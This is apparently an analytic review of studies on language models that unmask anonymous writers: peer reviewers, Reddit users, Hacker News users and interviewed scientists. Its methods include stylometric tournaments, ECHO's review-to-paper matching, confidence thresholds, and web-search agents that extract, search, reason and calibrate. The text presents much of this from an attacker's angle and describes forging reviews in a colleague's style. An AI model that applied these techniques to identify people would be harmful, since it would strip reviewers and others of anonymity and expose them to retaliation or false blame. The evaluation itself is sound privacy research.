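Using a language model to compare the target with tens of thousands of reviews would be slow and expensive, so the method filters them first. A small neural network turns each review into a vector, and the software keeps the 2,000 reviews whose vectors are closest to the target's. Zhang and Zhang describe these vectors as stylistic, but networks of this type learn to place texts with similar meanings close together, so the filter probably selects largely by subject. If it discards all of the reviewer's other reviews, the later steps cannot recover them.

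The 2,000 survivors then enter a tournament. The software shuffles them into groups of ten and asks a language model, in this case Gemini 2.0 Flash, which reviews in each group are most likely to share an author with the target. The top two go through to the next round, and the tournament ends once 20 or fewer are left. A single trial goes like this:

| Round | Reviews at the start | Groups, each needing one call to the model | Survivors | Points for first and second place |
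|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 200 | 400 | 2 and 1 |
| 2 | 400 | 40 | 80 | 10 and 5 |
| 3 | 80 | 8 | 16 | 50 and 25 |

That makes 248 calls. The software runs five such trials, reshuffling the groups each time, and ranks the reviews by their total points. A review that wins all three of its groups in one trial gets 62 points, while one that wins its first group in all five trials but loses in the second round each time gets 10.

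The repetition protects against an unlucky draw. If a review by the right person is grouped with two convincing reviews by other people and eliminated early, it still has four more chances.

Zhang and Zhang put the cost at about a dollar per trial, or five dollars for each target. (They also give about 6,000 tokens per trial, a token being a word or piece of a word. That must be the figure for one call, since eleven reviews would fill most of it. A whole trial would need about 1.5 million.)

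On the ICLR reviews, the top five results contained another review by the same person in 28% of cases, and the top 20 did in 44%. Random guessing would succeed in 0.03% and 0.13% of cases, according to the paper.

These striking numbers rest on only 25 cases, so 28% means seven cases and 44% means eleven. Since ICLR does not reveal who its reviewers are, Zhang and Zhang recruited nine participants, who entered reviews they had written and reported how many of the 20 results were also theirs. Sampling error alone would allow a true top-five rate from about 14% to 48%, and a true top-20 rate from about 27% to 63%. The uncertainty is wider than that because one participant with recognisable habits could account for several of the hits. Zhang and Zhang kept only the totals to protect the participants, so nobody can check the labels.

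Random guessing was also the only baseline in this experiment, and a very weak one. Somebody who reviews papers on one narrow problem every year might be easy to find by subject alone. The natural comparison would have been the filter by itself, taking its 20 closest reviews without any tournament. Without it, we can't tell from the ICLR result how much the language model's judgement added, or whether style contributed at all.

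(The chance figures are a little off as well. In the paper's worked example, four of 44,770 reviews are by the right person, and a random list of 20 would include at least one of them 0.18% of the time. The paper gives 0.014%. Even at the higher figure, the method did more than 200 times better than chance.)

The evidence for the tournament is better on other kinds of text. In a collection of 15,000 blog posts by 1,500 people, the top five included a post by the right author in 74% of cases. This fell to 40% when a single round of scoring replaced repeated elimination. But each blogger had nine other posts in the collection that would count as a match, and blog posts about daily life reveal more about their authors than reviews do.

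### Linking a review to the reviewer's own paper

Matching two anonymous reviews to the same reviewer doesn't reveal the reviewer's name. ECHO, Wang and Luo's method, gets around this by linking a review to the reviewer's own submission. It doesn't require a leak like the one at ICLR 2026, but it works only if the venue publishes both reviews and submissions while reviewing is still going on.

Double-blind conferences don't reveal which reviewer wrote which paper, so Wang and Luo built their test from F1000's signed reviews. They looked for people who had reviewed one article, written another in the same broad research area, and personally written a reply to that second article's reviewers, which conferences call a rebuttal. This left 298 usable cases from 37,673 reviews, involving 256 reviewers. For each case, the software had to pick out the reviewer's own article from a median of 414 candidates,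 using each candidate's title, abstract and rebuttal.

F1000 differs from a large conference in ways that could push the results up or down:

- A conference like ICLR has thousands of submissions, so a real pool would be much larger.
- F1000 covers many disciplines, and Wang and Luo split its articles into only eight areas. Candidates at a single conference would probably resemble each other more.
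- An F1000 rebuttal has one known writer. At a conference the whole team answers, which blurs the style.
- Editors or authors invite F1000's reviewers, whereas conferences assign papers by matching expertise.

People who sign their reviews also have no reason to avoid mentioning their own work, a difference that gets less attention in the paper. Wang and Luo removed names, addresses and affiliations from the reviews. They also prepared a stricter version without the titles of reviewers' own papers or sentences about their own research, but ran all their experiments on the less strict one. If a review recommends an article by title and that article is one of the candidates, the match is easy. Anonymous reviewers also recommend their own work, but presumably with more caution.

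Every case also has a correct answer in the pool. At a real conference, some reviewers have not submitted a paper, and for them ECHO would still rank someone else's paper first.

### How ECHO scores the candidates

ECHO first compares the review with each candidate on 46 signals of similarity. Of these, 44 concern content, such as shared technical terms or passages with similar meanings. In the paper's example, the review and the matching rebuttal discuss the same four tools for analysing gene activity and cite the same 2016 study. The other two signals compare the writing style of the review with that of the rebuttal only, because abstracts are short, formulaic and often written by several people.

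A raw similarity score means little by itself. Suppose a candidate's similarity to the review is 0.82. That would be impressive if the other candidates scored about 0.70, and unimpressive if they scored about 0.85. So ECHO standardises the score *x*ᵢₖ of candidate *i* on signal *k* against the rest of the pool:

*z*ᵢₖ = (*x*ᵢₖ − *μ*ₖ) / *σ*ₖ,

where *μ*ₖ and *σ*ₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that signal among the candidates for this review. With a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.04, a score of 0.82 becomes 3.

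ECHO then multiplies each standardised score by a weight *θ*ₖ and adds up the results:

*U*ᵢ = Σₖ *θ*ₖ *z*ᵢₖ.

A conditional-logit model, a standard tool for predicting which of several options is the right one, turns these totals into probabilities:

*P*ᵢ = exp(*U*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*U*ⱼ).

The software sets the weights to make the right papers as probable as possible in a set of training cases. Wang and Luo always tested it on reviewers who were not in that set.

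Suppose there are just two signals, content with a weight of 0.8 and style with a weight of 0.5. A candidate with standardised scores of 3 for content and 1 for style gets *U* = 2.9, and exp(2.9) is about 18. An average candidate gets *U* = 0, and exp(0) is 1, so the first candidate is about 18 times as likely to be the reviewer's paper. If the other 413 candidates were all average, the first would have only about a 4% probability but would still rank first.

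In the second stage, a language model reads the review alongside each of the 20 best candidates. It scores each pair from 0 to 100 for how likely the same researcher is to have written the review and the rebuttal, considering both expertise and writing habits. ECHO standardises these scores too and blends them with the first-stage totals:

*U*′ᵢ = *α* *z*(*U*ᵢ) + (1 − *α*) *z*(*s*ᵢ),

where *s*ᵢ is the language model's score and *α* sets how much the first stage counts. For GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, the best value was 0.5. For the stronger GPT-6 Astra it was between 0 and 0.1, so once Astra has the shortlist, the 46 signals hardly matter.

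| Method | Right paper ranked first | Right paper in top ten | Cost for 298 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.5% | 5.3% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna reading every candidate | 18.5% | 44.6% | $40.90 |
| ECHO, first stage only | 26.5% | 58.7% | – |
| ECHO with GPT-6 Luna | 34.6% | 63.4% | $2.74 |
| ECHO with Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.3% | 64.8% | $81 |
| ECHO with GPT-6 Astra | 56.4% | 66.4% | $143 |

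The result for Claude Opus 5.5 is probably a little low, because the model declined to score some of the pairs.

The attack costs about one cent per review with Luna and about 48 cents with Astra. Luna did worse when given every candidate than when given only a shortlist. Perhaps a small model gives high scores to a few wrong papers in any large pool, and the first stage removes most of these before the model scores them.

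The shortlist also limits the stronger models. It contained the right paper in only 67.4% of cases, so no second stage can pick the right paper more often than that. When the right paper was on the shortlist, Astra ranked it first 84% of the time.

Wang and Luo removed this limit for 20 randomly chosen reviews by having Astra read every candidate. The right paper was in the top ten for 19 of the 20, compared with 16 for ECHO with Astra. These 20 seem to have been easier than average, since ECHO with Astra ranked the right paper first for 75% of them, compared with 56.4% of the full set. Reading every candidate cost about $11 per review. At that rate, the whole benchmark would cost about $3,400, but an author with a grudge has only three or four reviews to investigate.

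### How much comes from style

Wang and Luo repeated the test with Luna using only the content signals or only the style signals:

| Signals used | Right paper ranked first | Right paper in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | 28.9% | 59.4% |
| Writing style only | 24.8% | 48.3% |
| Both | 34.6% | 63.4% |

The table exaggerates the contribution of writing style by making it look almost as informative as content. These runs appear to include the second stage, in which the language model reads the candidate's abstract and rebuttal in full. "Writing style only" therefore describes how the software drew up the shortlist, while the final ranking also drew on expertise. One of the two style signals also comes from a neural network that reads the unmasked text, including technical terms.

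The other signal is the paper's purest measure of style. It masks about half of the words, including every noun, adjective and number, and then counts 122 features, among them 85 function words and 17 punctuation marks. By itself, it put the right paper in the top ten in 19.5% of cases, compared with 5.3% expected by chance. The best single content network, which compared reviews with rebuttals, reached 43.6%.

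The content signals supplied an average of 1.12 bits of information, compared with 0.43 bits from the style signals. This difference helps explain why the right paper stayed in the top ten about half the time even after an AI model had heavily rewritten the reviews.

Wang and Luo also tested three neural networks that other researchers had built to capture authorship or style. All three lost most of their accuracy on masked text, and Wang and Luo conclude that these networks mainly detect topic. That may be right, but a network trained on ordinary prose might also lose accuracy because every other word in the text is a placeholder.

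Content also seems to help newer models identify reviewers. Desai and colleagues asked models to name the writers of ICML 2020 reviews and explain their answers. Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation mentioned technical reasoning or earlier research, and less often when it mentioned the review's layout. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but the pattern fits ECHO's results.

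Desai and colleagues also tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could identify a paper's authors from topic alone, using 34 recent papers on language processing. They gave it five keywords about each paper and asked for two researchers who work on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases. With the title and abstract, it did so in 53%. When it was given the full text and required to name the author, it was right in 76%. This last increase can't be attributed to style alone, because the full text also contains far more technical detail than the abstract.

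## How models name a writer from a single text

An attacker without a list of suspects can paste a text into a chatbot and ask who wrote it. Desai and colleagues tested this on 18,677 texts. Most were peer reviews whose writers' names had never been public, so no model could have memorised who wrote them.

### The queries and the texts

Each query contained one text and an instruction to name its author, or to give a best guess if unsure. This was open-world attribution without web access, so the models had to rely on parametric knowledge to come up with a name. They also had to list the features they noticed, explain which ones decided their answer, and state their confidence.

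Desai and colleagues sent the queries through programming interfaces because chat apps and coding tools can give the model information about the user's account. In an early trial with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model quoted the account holder's email address when attributing a text that person had written.

The texts fall into three groups:

- **ICML 2020 reviews.** There are 15,136 of these, by 3,342 people. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the paper who had been the conference's programme co-chair, ran these experiments himself, and the other authors never saw the reviews.
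- **Private reviews.** Four of the paper's authors and two doctoral students contributed 398 reviews they had written between 2015 and 2026. Of these, 132 are meta-reviews, in which a senior reviewer sums up the other reports and recommends a decision.
- **Recent public texts.** These are 1,559 signed reviews from 47 journals, 120 papers on natural language processing (NLP), 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words. All of them appeared after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026.

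Desai and colleagues removed bylines, acknowledgements and bibliographies from the papers, and reviewers' names from the reviews. They kept in-text citations, including those to the writer's own work.

### Results by model

The table shows how often each model named the right person. For papers, any co-author counts as right.

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
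|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.4% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Private reviews | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Public reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| NLP papers | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

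Anyone can download DeepSeek's model and run it privately, but it was the weakest of the five and was right for fewer than one in ten texts of each kind. The other four are available only through their developers.

Fable came out seven weeks after Opus, and Desai and colleagues read its lead as a sign of rapid progress. They probably overstate the speed, because Fable also belongs to a more expensive line of models. In the paper's separate tests on AI-written text, Fable cost about 20 cents per document and Opus about 5 cents. Fable also ran with a higher reasoning setting, but in a smaller test on Reddit comments this setting made only about one percentage point of difference.

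The ICML result matters most for peer review. Its random sampling error would be less than two percentage points either way, even if the models identified either all of a person's reviews or none of them. A random guess from a list of all 3,342 reviewers would be right 0.03% of the time, and the models did not have the list.

The private reviews give almost the same figure for Fable, but they come from only six people, and two senior researchers wrote 174 of the 266 ordinary reviews. Opus named those two for 66% of their ordinary reviews and the other four people for 23% of theirs. Averaged by person, Fable's accuracy falls from 56% to 49%, and Opus's from 41% to 30%. (The 56% circulated widely because the first version of the paper had only these six reviewers. Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, quotes it for an audience of philosophers.)

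Meta-reviews are harder to attribute. Fable named the writers of 68% of the ordinary private reviews but only 31% of the meta-reviews. Meta-reviews are much shorter, and because they summarize other people's reports, they presumably contain less of the writer's own thinking.

Accuracy on the public reviews looks low mainly because many reviewers now seem to use AI to write them. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-generated, and the models rarely named who had submitted them. Fable named the writers of 39% of the other 789 reviews, and of 45% of the 571 that Pangram labelled fully human.

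Fable's figure was 78% for the 90 reviews from *Nature* and its sister journals. These reviewers are prominent experts who had agreed to sign. Weinberg remarks that giving up anonymity is typically a privilege of relatively senior and secure academics, so a model is more likely to know the people who sign than those who stay anonymous. The 78% therefore probably overstates the risk to an anonymous reviewer at the same journals.

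Fable named a co-author for 57% of the 90 papers that Pangram did not label AI-generated, and for 85% of the 34 that Pangram labelled fully human. A paper has several authors, so a model has several chances to be right.

The Reddit test was stricter because the model had to produce the exact username. Fable did so for 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but for only 13% in a forum where people ask anthropologists questions. It named 26% of the 860 users at least once.

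### Exposure to the writer in training

Desai and colleagues attribute these results to exposure, meaning how much of a person's writing the model saw in training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge number of texts. Clues to who is writing make the next word easier to predict, so associating certain habits and interests with certain people improves the model's predictions. *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues informally that the skill is a by-product of reading most of the internet and that Anthropic probably never trained for it.

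Nobody outside the companies can check this directly, because the training data is secret, but the indirect evidence is good. Fable named the writers of 2% of Reddit comments by people who had not posted in the forum over a year, 13% by people with 1 to 50 posts, and 69% by people with more than 500. It also named the writers of all 34 stories by authors with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, but only 3 of 71 stories by authors without a Goodreads profile.

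Desai and colleagues also found a way to estimate exposure by asking the models. They gave a model only a person's name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. They asked twice and averaged the answers.

On the ICML reviews, Fable named none of the reviewers it had rated 0 and 76% of those it had rated 3. Opus and Gemini 4 Argon showed the same pattern across the other texts, naming 1% to 4% of people rated 0 and about 60% of people rated 3.

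These ratings predicted success better than any outside measure. If you pick one Reddit account that Opus identified and one that it did not, the identified account has the higher rating 89% of the time, but more posts only 78% of the time. Among the ICML reviewers, the best outside measure was how often a person's name appears near the name of a machine-learning conference in Dolma, an open collection of training text. Its correlation with Fable's success was 0.31. The correlation for the number of papers a reviewer had published was only 0.13, perhaps because senior researchers put their names on many papers that other people write.

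One model's ratings also predict another model's success. Opus named the writer of 56% of stories by people whom Argon had rated 1.5 or higher, and of 0.7% of the rest. This suggests that a model isn't just giving high ratings to names that come to mind easily for some other reason.

Models can sometimes identify writers to whom they gave a low rating. Opus named 6 of 16 *Nature*-family reviewers it had rated below 1.5. More than half of Argon's correct answers on Reddit were for accounts it had rated that low, although it named the writer for only 6% of their comments. The ratings also apply only to current models, and a later model may have been trained on more text.

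The cleanest test of the exposure theory would be to train two models that differ only in whether their data includes a particular person's writing. Without that test, other causes could explain some of the pattern. For example, well-known novelists may have more distinctive styles than beginners, which would make them easier to recognise even with the same exposure.

### What extra reasoning adds

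Current models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can set its length. Desai and colleagues varied this setting on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. The table shows how often Fable was right, grouped by how familiar it had rated the account.

| Familiarity (average rating) | Low | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar (0–0.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
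| A little familiar (0.75–1.5) | 8% | 7% | 18% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar (1.75–2.5) | 70% | 72% | 71% | 85% |
| Very familiar (2.75–3) | 88% | 90% | 90% | 89% |

Fable recognises very familiar writers at once, so more reasoning adds nothing. Reasoning helps most with writers who are only slightly familiar. Desai and colleagues compare this to factual questions, where reasoning helps models recall obscure facts more than well-known ones. For instance, a model might be able to recall a name only after working out the writer's field and their position on a dispute.

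The increase from 8% to 38% comes from only 19 accounts, so its size is very uncertain. The paper's text reports it as 8.4% to 44.2%, apparently because it compares only comments that Fable answered at both settings. Opus shows a similar rise for slightly familiar accounts, from 11% to 34%, which makes a fluke less likely.

The main results use the high effort setting for Fable and the medium setting for Opus. An attacker who chose the maximum setting would probably do better than these results, mostly against people with a modest public record.

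### Style, expertise and the reasons models give

A model can recognize a writer by their wording or their ideas, and the experiments only partly separate the two. Desai and colleagues tested Opus on the public reviews. It named the right reviewer 2% of the time when given only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, compared with 28% when it read the review itself. Knowing who works on a topic is therefore rarely enough to name the reviewer. But a review also reveals which objections its writer thinks of and which earlier work they know, and this test does not separate those clues from style.

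When another model reworded the texts, accuracy fell sharply on the private reviews but only slightly on papers, which suggests that wording helps identify the writer of a review more than the writer of a paper.

The best evidence that style alone can identify a writer is informal. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving chatbots her own writing in genres she had never published in. Claude and ChatGPT both named her as the writer of a film review, but Gemini named someone else. According to the blog post *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked her first from 125 words of an unpublished essay. The film review's topic can't have helped the models much, but her opinions and way of arguing might have.

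Other people have reported the same experience, and *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory*, a page of links on the subject, collects several reports from 2026. These reports show that models can recognise a writer, but not how often they do, because few people post about a model failing to recognise them.

Self-citation is a much cruder clue. Of the 1,559 public reviews, 106 cite the reviewer's own work, and Fable named the writers of 80% of these, compared with 17% of the rest. So about a quarter of its correct answers on public reviews came from the 7% that contained a self-citation.

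When models explain why they named a writer, they usually cite both wording and content. For one review written for a *Nature* journal, Fable cited the reviewer's mention of their own field, a specialist's view of a dispute in that field, and British spelling with slightly non-native grammar. For a signed story in *The New Yorker*, it named Joyce Carol Oates with 93% confidence and cited the combination of her sentence structure and subject matter.

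The factual claims in these explanations are mostly accurate. Desai and colleagues had Argon check claims about the outside world that four of the models made while discussing ICML reviews. Argon found support for 96% of the claims it could assess. But most of the models' observations were about the review itself or speculated about its writer, and contained no such claim to check.

A true statement in a model's explanation can also have had little or no influence on its answer. In another part of the same paper, on detecting AI-written text, Opus often argued that a person must have written a text because it mentioned a date before language models existed. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 texts to 2026, at most four of its verdicts changed, no more than when they reran the same query.

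They do not report a similar test for naming people, such as changing a reviewer's British spelling to American. Until someone runs one, the explanations are better evidence of whether a model has recognised the writer than of how it did so. Fable tends to mention a review's layout when its answer is wrong, probably because it had found nothing more specific.

### When a confident answer is right

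The prompt pushed the models to guess, so most of their answers were wrong, and a wrong answer usually names a real person. When ChatGPT and Gemini failed to identify Piper, they named other well-known online writers. An attacker therefore needs to know which answers to believe, and Fable's stated confidence is a good guide.

For the public texts, Fable stated a confidence of at least 25% in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Out of 100 texts, then:

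- it names a writer with at least 25% confidence for 25, of which about 22 are right and 3 wrong
- it is less confident about the other 75, of which about 5 are right and 70 wrong

An attacker who ignores every answer with a stated confidence below 25% would lose only a fifth of the correct names and avoid almost all of the false ones. The threshold is low because Fable is underconfident. Its stated confidence averaged 17%, but 27% of its answers were right.

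The other models are less useful to an attacker in this respect. The table shows what the same threshold gives for each of them.

| Model | Confident answers per 100 texts | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25 | 22 | 3 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 14 | 4 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27 | 14 | 13 | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16 | 8 | 8 | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72 | 5 | 67 | 7% |

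Argon and Opus correctly identify about the same number of people, but Argon makes three times as many false accusations as Opus. DeepSeek's confidence doesn't indicate whether it has named the right person. Anyone who chose DeepSeek because it runs privately would get mostly false accusations.

Fable's precision of 87% applies to this mix of texts, about half journal reviews and two fifths Reddit comments. Precision would be lower in a group with fewer writers whom Fable can recognise, unless it also made fewer confident mistakes. Desai and colleagues do not give the equivalent figure for the ICML reviews.

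Asking a model the same question several times is another way to find its reliable answers. Desai and colleagues ran Fable five times on 1,240 Reddit comments. Its overall accuracy barely changed, but it gave the same answer all five times for only 404 comments, and 310 of those answers (77%) were right. An attacker who acted only on unanimous answers would therefore be right less often than one who used stated confidence on the public texts as a whole. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that an answer is right, because Fable named the same wrong person every time for up to 94 comments.

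### How far the ICML result can be trusted

Memorisation can't explain the ICML result, because the reviewers' names were never public. It also can't explain Opus's results on the public texts, which all appeared after Opus was released. Memorisation is harder to rule out for Fable, which came out about ten days after the collection of public texts ended. Fable's stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but Desai and colleagues point out that such dates generally cover only pretraining, so later training could have included newer text. Any such exposure seems unlikely to matter much, since Fable did better on the unpublished reviews than on any of the public collections.

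The rules for counting an answer as correct were looser for the ICML reviews than for most of the other texts. They allowed abbreviated first names and missing or extra middle names, so a wrong answer could count as correct when several researchers share a surname and an initial. Requiring an exact match lowers Fable's score from 55.4% to 50.1%. Desai and colleagues checked the looser matches and found few false ones, so the true figure is probably closer to 55%.

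A bigger gap is that nobody has checked the ICML reviews for self-citations or run a topic-only comparison on them, because the ethics approval did not cover further experiments. Reviewers do ask authors to cite the reviewers' own work. But if self-citations were as common in the ICML reviews as in the public ones, and Fable had named every reviewer who cited themselves, it would still have named about 52% of the rest. Self-citation could explain most of the result only if ICML reviewers cited themselves far more often than the public reviewers did.

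The choice of people matters more. Reviewers at a large machine-learning conference are mostly active researchers in a field where papers, code and arguments are freely available online. Fable's accuracy was at most 76% at any level of familiarity and zero for people unfamiliar to it. Its overall accuracy was 55%, so at least 73% of the reviews must have come from people who were at least slightly familiar to it. The journal reviewers were less familiar. For 62% of the journal reviews, Opus rated its familiarity with the reviewer below 1.5. Someone who reviews for a small journal and has published a few papers behind a paywall faces a much lower risk than the ICML figure suggests.

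The age of the reviews also affects what the result means. Someone who was a doctoral student in 2020 has had six years to publish, and the models have been trained on those publications. The test therefore measures the risk of being identified today from an old review, not the risk to a newcomer who writes a review this year. The 2020 reviews also predate ChatGPT, and the models can rarely name the many reviewers who now use AI to write.

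For archived reviews, though, the result means that a reviewer who was safe in 2020 because no model had been trained on their work may be identifiable now.

### Crediting an imitation to the person imitated

If a model has learned how someone writes, it may also be able to write like them. For each of 565 Reddit accounts, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the username and the name of a forum, and had it write two comments in that person's style. They then gave each imitation back to Opus and asked who had written it. "Familiar" in the table means a rating of at least 1.5.

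| Accounts | Number | Opus credited an imitation to the account |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, and Opus had identified their real comments | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Familiar, but Opus had not identified them | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| Not familiar, but Opus had identified them | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| Neither | 149 | 0 |

The second row suggests that Opus may rate a username as highly familiar because it has seen the name often, even if it hasn't learned how the owner writes. In that case, it can neither recognise nor imitate the owner's writing.

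The test favours the imitations because the same model wrote and judged them. Opus may have recognised its own idea of a person, which could be a caricature that no regular reader of the forum would accept. Desai and colleagues did not test whether the imitations fooled human readers. In an informal trial, the older Claude Opus 4.7 also seemed to attribute Claude's imitations of a well-known political writer to that writer, although they read like typical AI prose.

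An attribution that looks correct can be the result of forgery. Someone who wanted a colleague to be blamed for a hostile review could have a model write it in that colleague's style. If the paper's author then asked a model who wrote the review, it might name the colleague. The risk is greatest for colleagues whom models already recognise.

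## How models with web search assemble clues into an identity

A model without web access can name only people it learned about in training. With a search engine, it can also name other people if the text contains enough facts about them and the same facts are online.

Suppose an anonymous interviewee mentions a laboratory in northern Norway, a switch from genetics to sea ice, and a second postdoc that began in 2021. None of these invented details identifies anyone on its own, but a model can list them, search for people who study sea ice in that region, and read their web pages. If it finds three candidates and only one has worked on genetics, that person is a likely answer. If the pages don't cover anyone's earlier career, the model should decline to answer.

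Lermen and colleagues call these steps extract, search, reason and calibrate. Calibrating means attaching a confidence level to each match so that the attacker can discard doubtful ones.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, had already shown that models are good at the first step. They had nine models infer eight attributes, including age, income and location, from the comments of 520 Reddit users, but did not try to name anyone. In one example, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 places them in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. The best model's first guesses were about 85% accurate, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers and 240 times their speed. Human readers, who could search the web for the harder cases, had also supplied the answers counted as correct, so the 85% measures agreement with their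 judgements rather than with verified facts.

### Agents on the open web

Lermen and colleagues tested the whole procedure with an agent, a model that chooses its own searches and which pages to open. They began with people who were not anonymous so that they could check the agent's identifications. The largest group was 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles in their forum biographies. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames, personal web addresses and code repositories, but kept employers, places and interests.

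There were also two small groups from Reddit, one of academics whose usernames revealed their real names and one of people who had posted their LinkedIn address to get résumé advice. A fourth group consisted of scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published.

| Targets | Number | Right | Wrong | No answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 (67%) | 25 | 86 | 90% |
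| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 (52%) | 5 | 7 | 72% |
| Reddit users seeking career advice | 36 | 9 (25%) | 1 | 26 | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 (27%) | 2 | 22 | 82% |

(The first row adds up to 337, and the paper does not account for the missing user.)

Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correctly identified Hacker News user. The agent took minutes to do work that Lermen and colleagues estimate would take a human investigator hours.

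The 67% is a poor guide to how often the agent would identify someone who is trying to hide. People who link to their LinkedIn profile have no reason to be careful about mentioning their employer. The agent also worked from a summary of everything a person had posted, which is far more than one peer review contains. It did worst on the career-advice group, probably because many of its members discussed software in general terms and rarely mentioned an employer or project.

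### Identifying scientists from interviews

The scientists' interviews are a more realistic test, because nobody had to anonymize them for the experiment. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted transcripts of its AI interviewing professionals about their use of AI. Of these professionals, 125 were scientists, and each described a recent research project.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) first had a model pick out the transcripts that discussed published work, which left 24. A second model with web search then looked for matching publications and rated its confidence in each. It gave its highest rating in seven cases, and Li accepted six of these after checking them by hand. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

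Finding the paper doesn't always identify the interviewee, who could be any of its authors. But some of the matches were theses, which have only one author.

The seventh case is the most relevant to double-blind review because the project was probably still under review, so there was no publication to find. The search still found earlier papers by heavily overlapping groups of authors, and the methods in those papers had developed in a way that closely matched the interview. Li did not count this as a success, and nobody has confirmed it. If the match was right, a description of unpublished work led to its authors through their earlier papers, and a curious reviewer would want to make the same connection.

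Lermen and colleagues repeated the attack and reported finding 50% more scientists than Li, but they also tried 33 transcripts to Li's 24, so the success rate rose only from 25% to 27%. Li and Lermen's team both judged their matches by comparing transcripts with publications, and neither could confirm them with the people involved.

It is less clear whether these scientists had been promised confidentiality. Li quotes an assurance that nothing participants shared would be "personally attributed" to them, but it comes from the script for the general workforce, not the one for scientists. Anthropic told Li that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li argues that participants could still reasonably have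 expected anonymity.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, later used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, to search for all 1,250 interviewees. They accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, which left 43 matches, or 3.4% of interviewees. The rate was higher among scientists describing a publication, who were a minority of the interviewees.

### Matching accounts in a fixed pool

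When an agent searches the open web, it is hard to tell how much the search engine contributes or how many people the agent is choosing between. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that searches a fixed pool of candidates. It turns a summary of each person's posts into a vector and finds the candidates closest to the target. Language models then pick the best match from this shortlist and estimate how likely it is to be right.

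They tested it on three collections where they knew the right answer because they had either removed a public link or split one person's posts into two artificial accounts.

| Collection | How they knew the right answer | Targets | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Hacker News | users had linked their own accounts | 987 | about 89,000 | 45.1% |
| Reddit film forums | posts in the main film forum split from posts in five smaller ones | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% |
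| Reddit over time | earlier comments split from later ones, with a year's gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | about a third |

The first test goes from a named person on LinkedIn to their Hacker News account, the opposite direction from the agent experiments.

At the looser standard of 90% precision, recall was 54.2% for LinkedIn and 8.5% for the film forums. An older method, which compared lists of attributes such as employers and programming languages, managed 0.1% on LinkedIn at either standard. Most of the gain at 99% precision came from having models compare the candidates, since the vector search alone reached only 4.4%. (The 45.1% may be too high. In a passage on pool size, the paper gives 33.0% for what appears to be the same test.)

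The system's success in the film experiment depended heavily on the amount of evidence. It had only what people had written about films, and nearly half of them had discussed just one film in both places. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of those people, but 48.1% of people who had discussed ten or more films in both places. An attacker who has already linked several reviews to the same person could therefore learn much more from them than from one short review, which may reveal little.

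Enlarging the pool made less difference. The table shows recall at 90% precision when Lermen and colleagues varied the number of Hacker News candidates. The last row is an extrapolation.

| Candidates | Vector search alone | With models comparing candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.0% | 82.0% |
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.3% | 63.2% |
| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% |
| 1 million | 12.1% | 45.1% |

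The last column falls by about nine percentage points each time the pool grows tenfold. The fitted line is

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 log₁₀ *N*,

where *N* is the number of candidates. The extrapolation assumes that a million people would be as easy to tell apart as the users of one technology forum, which nobody has tested.

In all of these results, the right person is in the pool. Lermen and colleagues also used the collection split over time to estimate how well matching would work if most targets had no match. They report recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even when only one target in 10,000 has a match.

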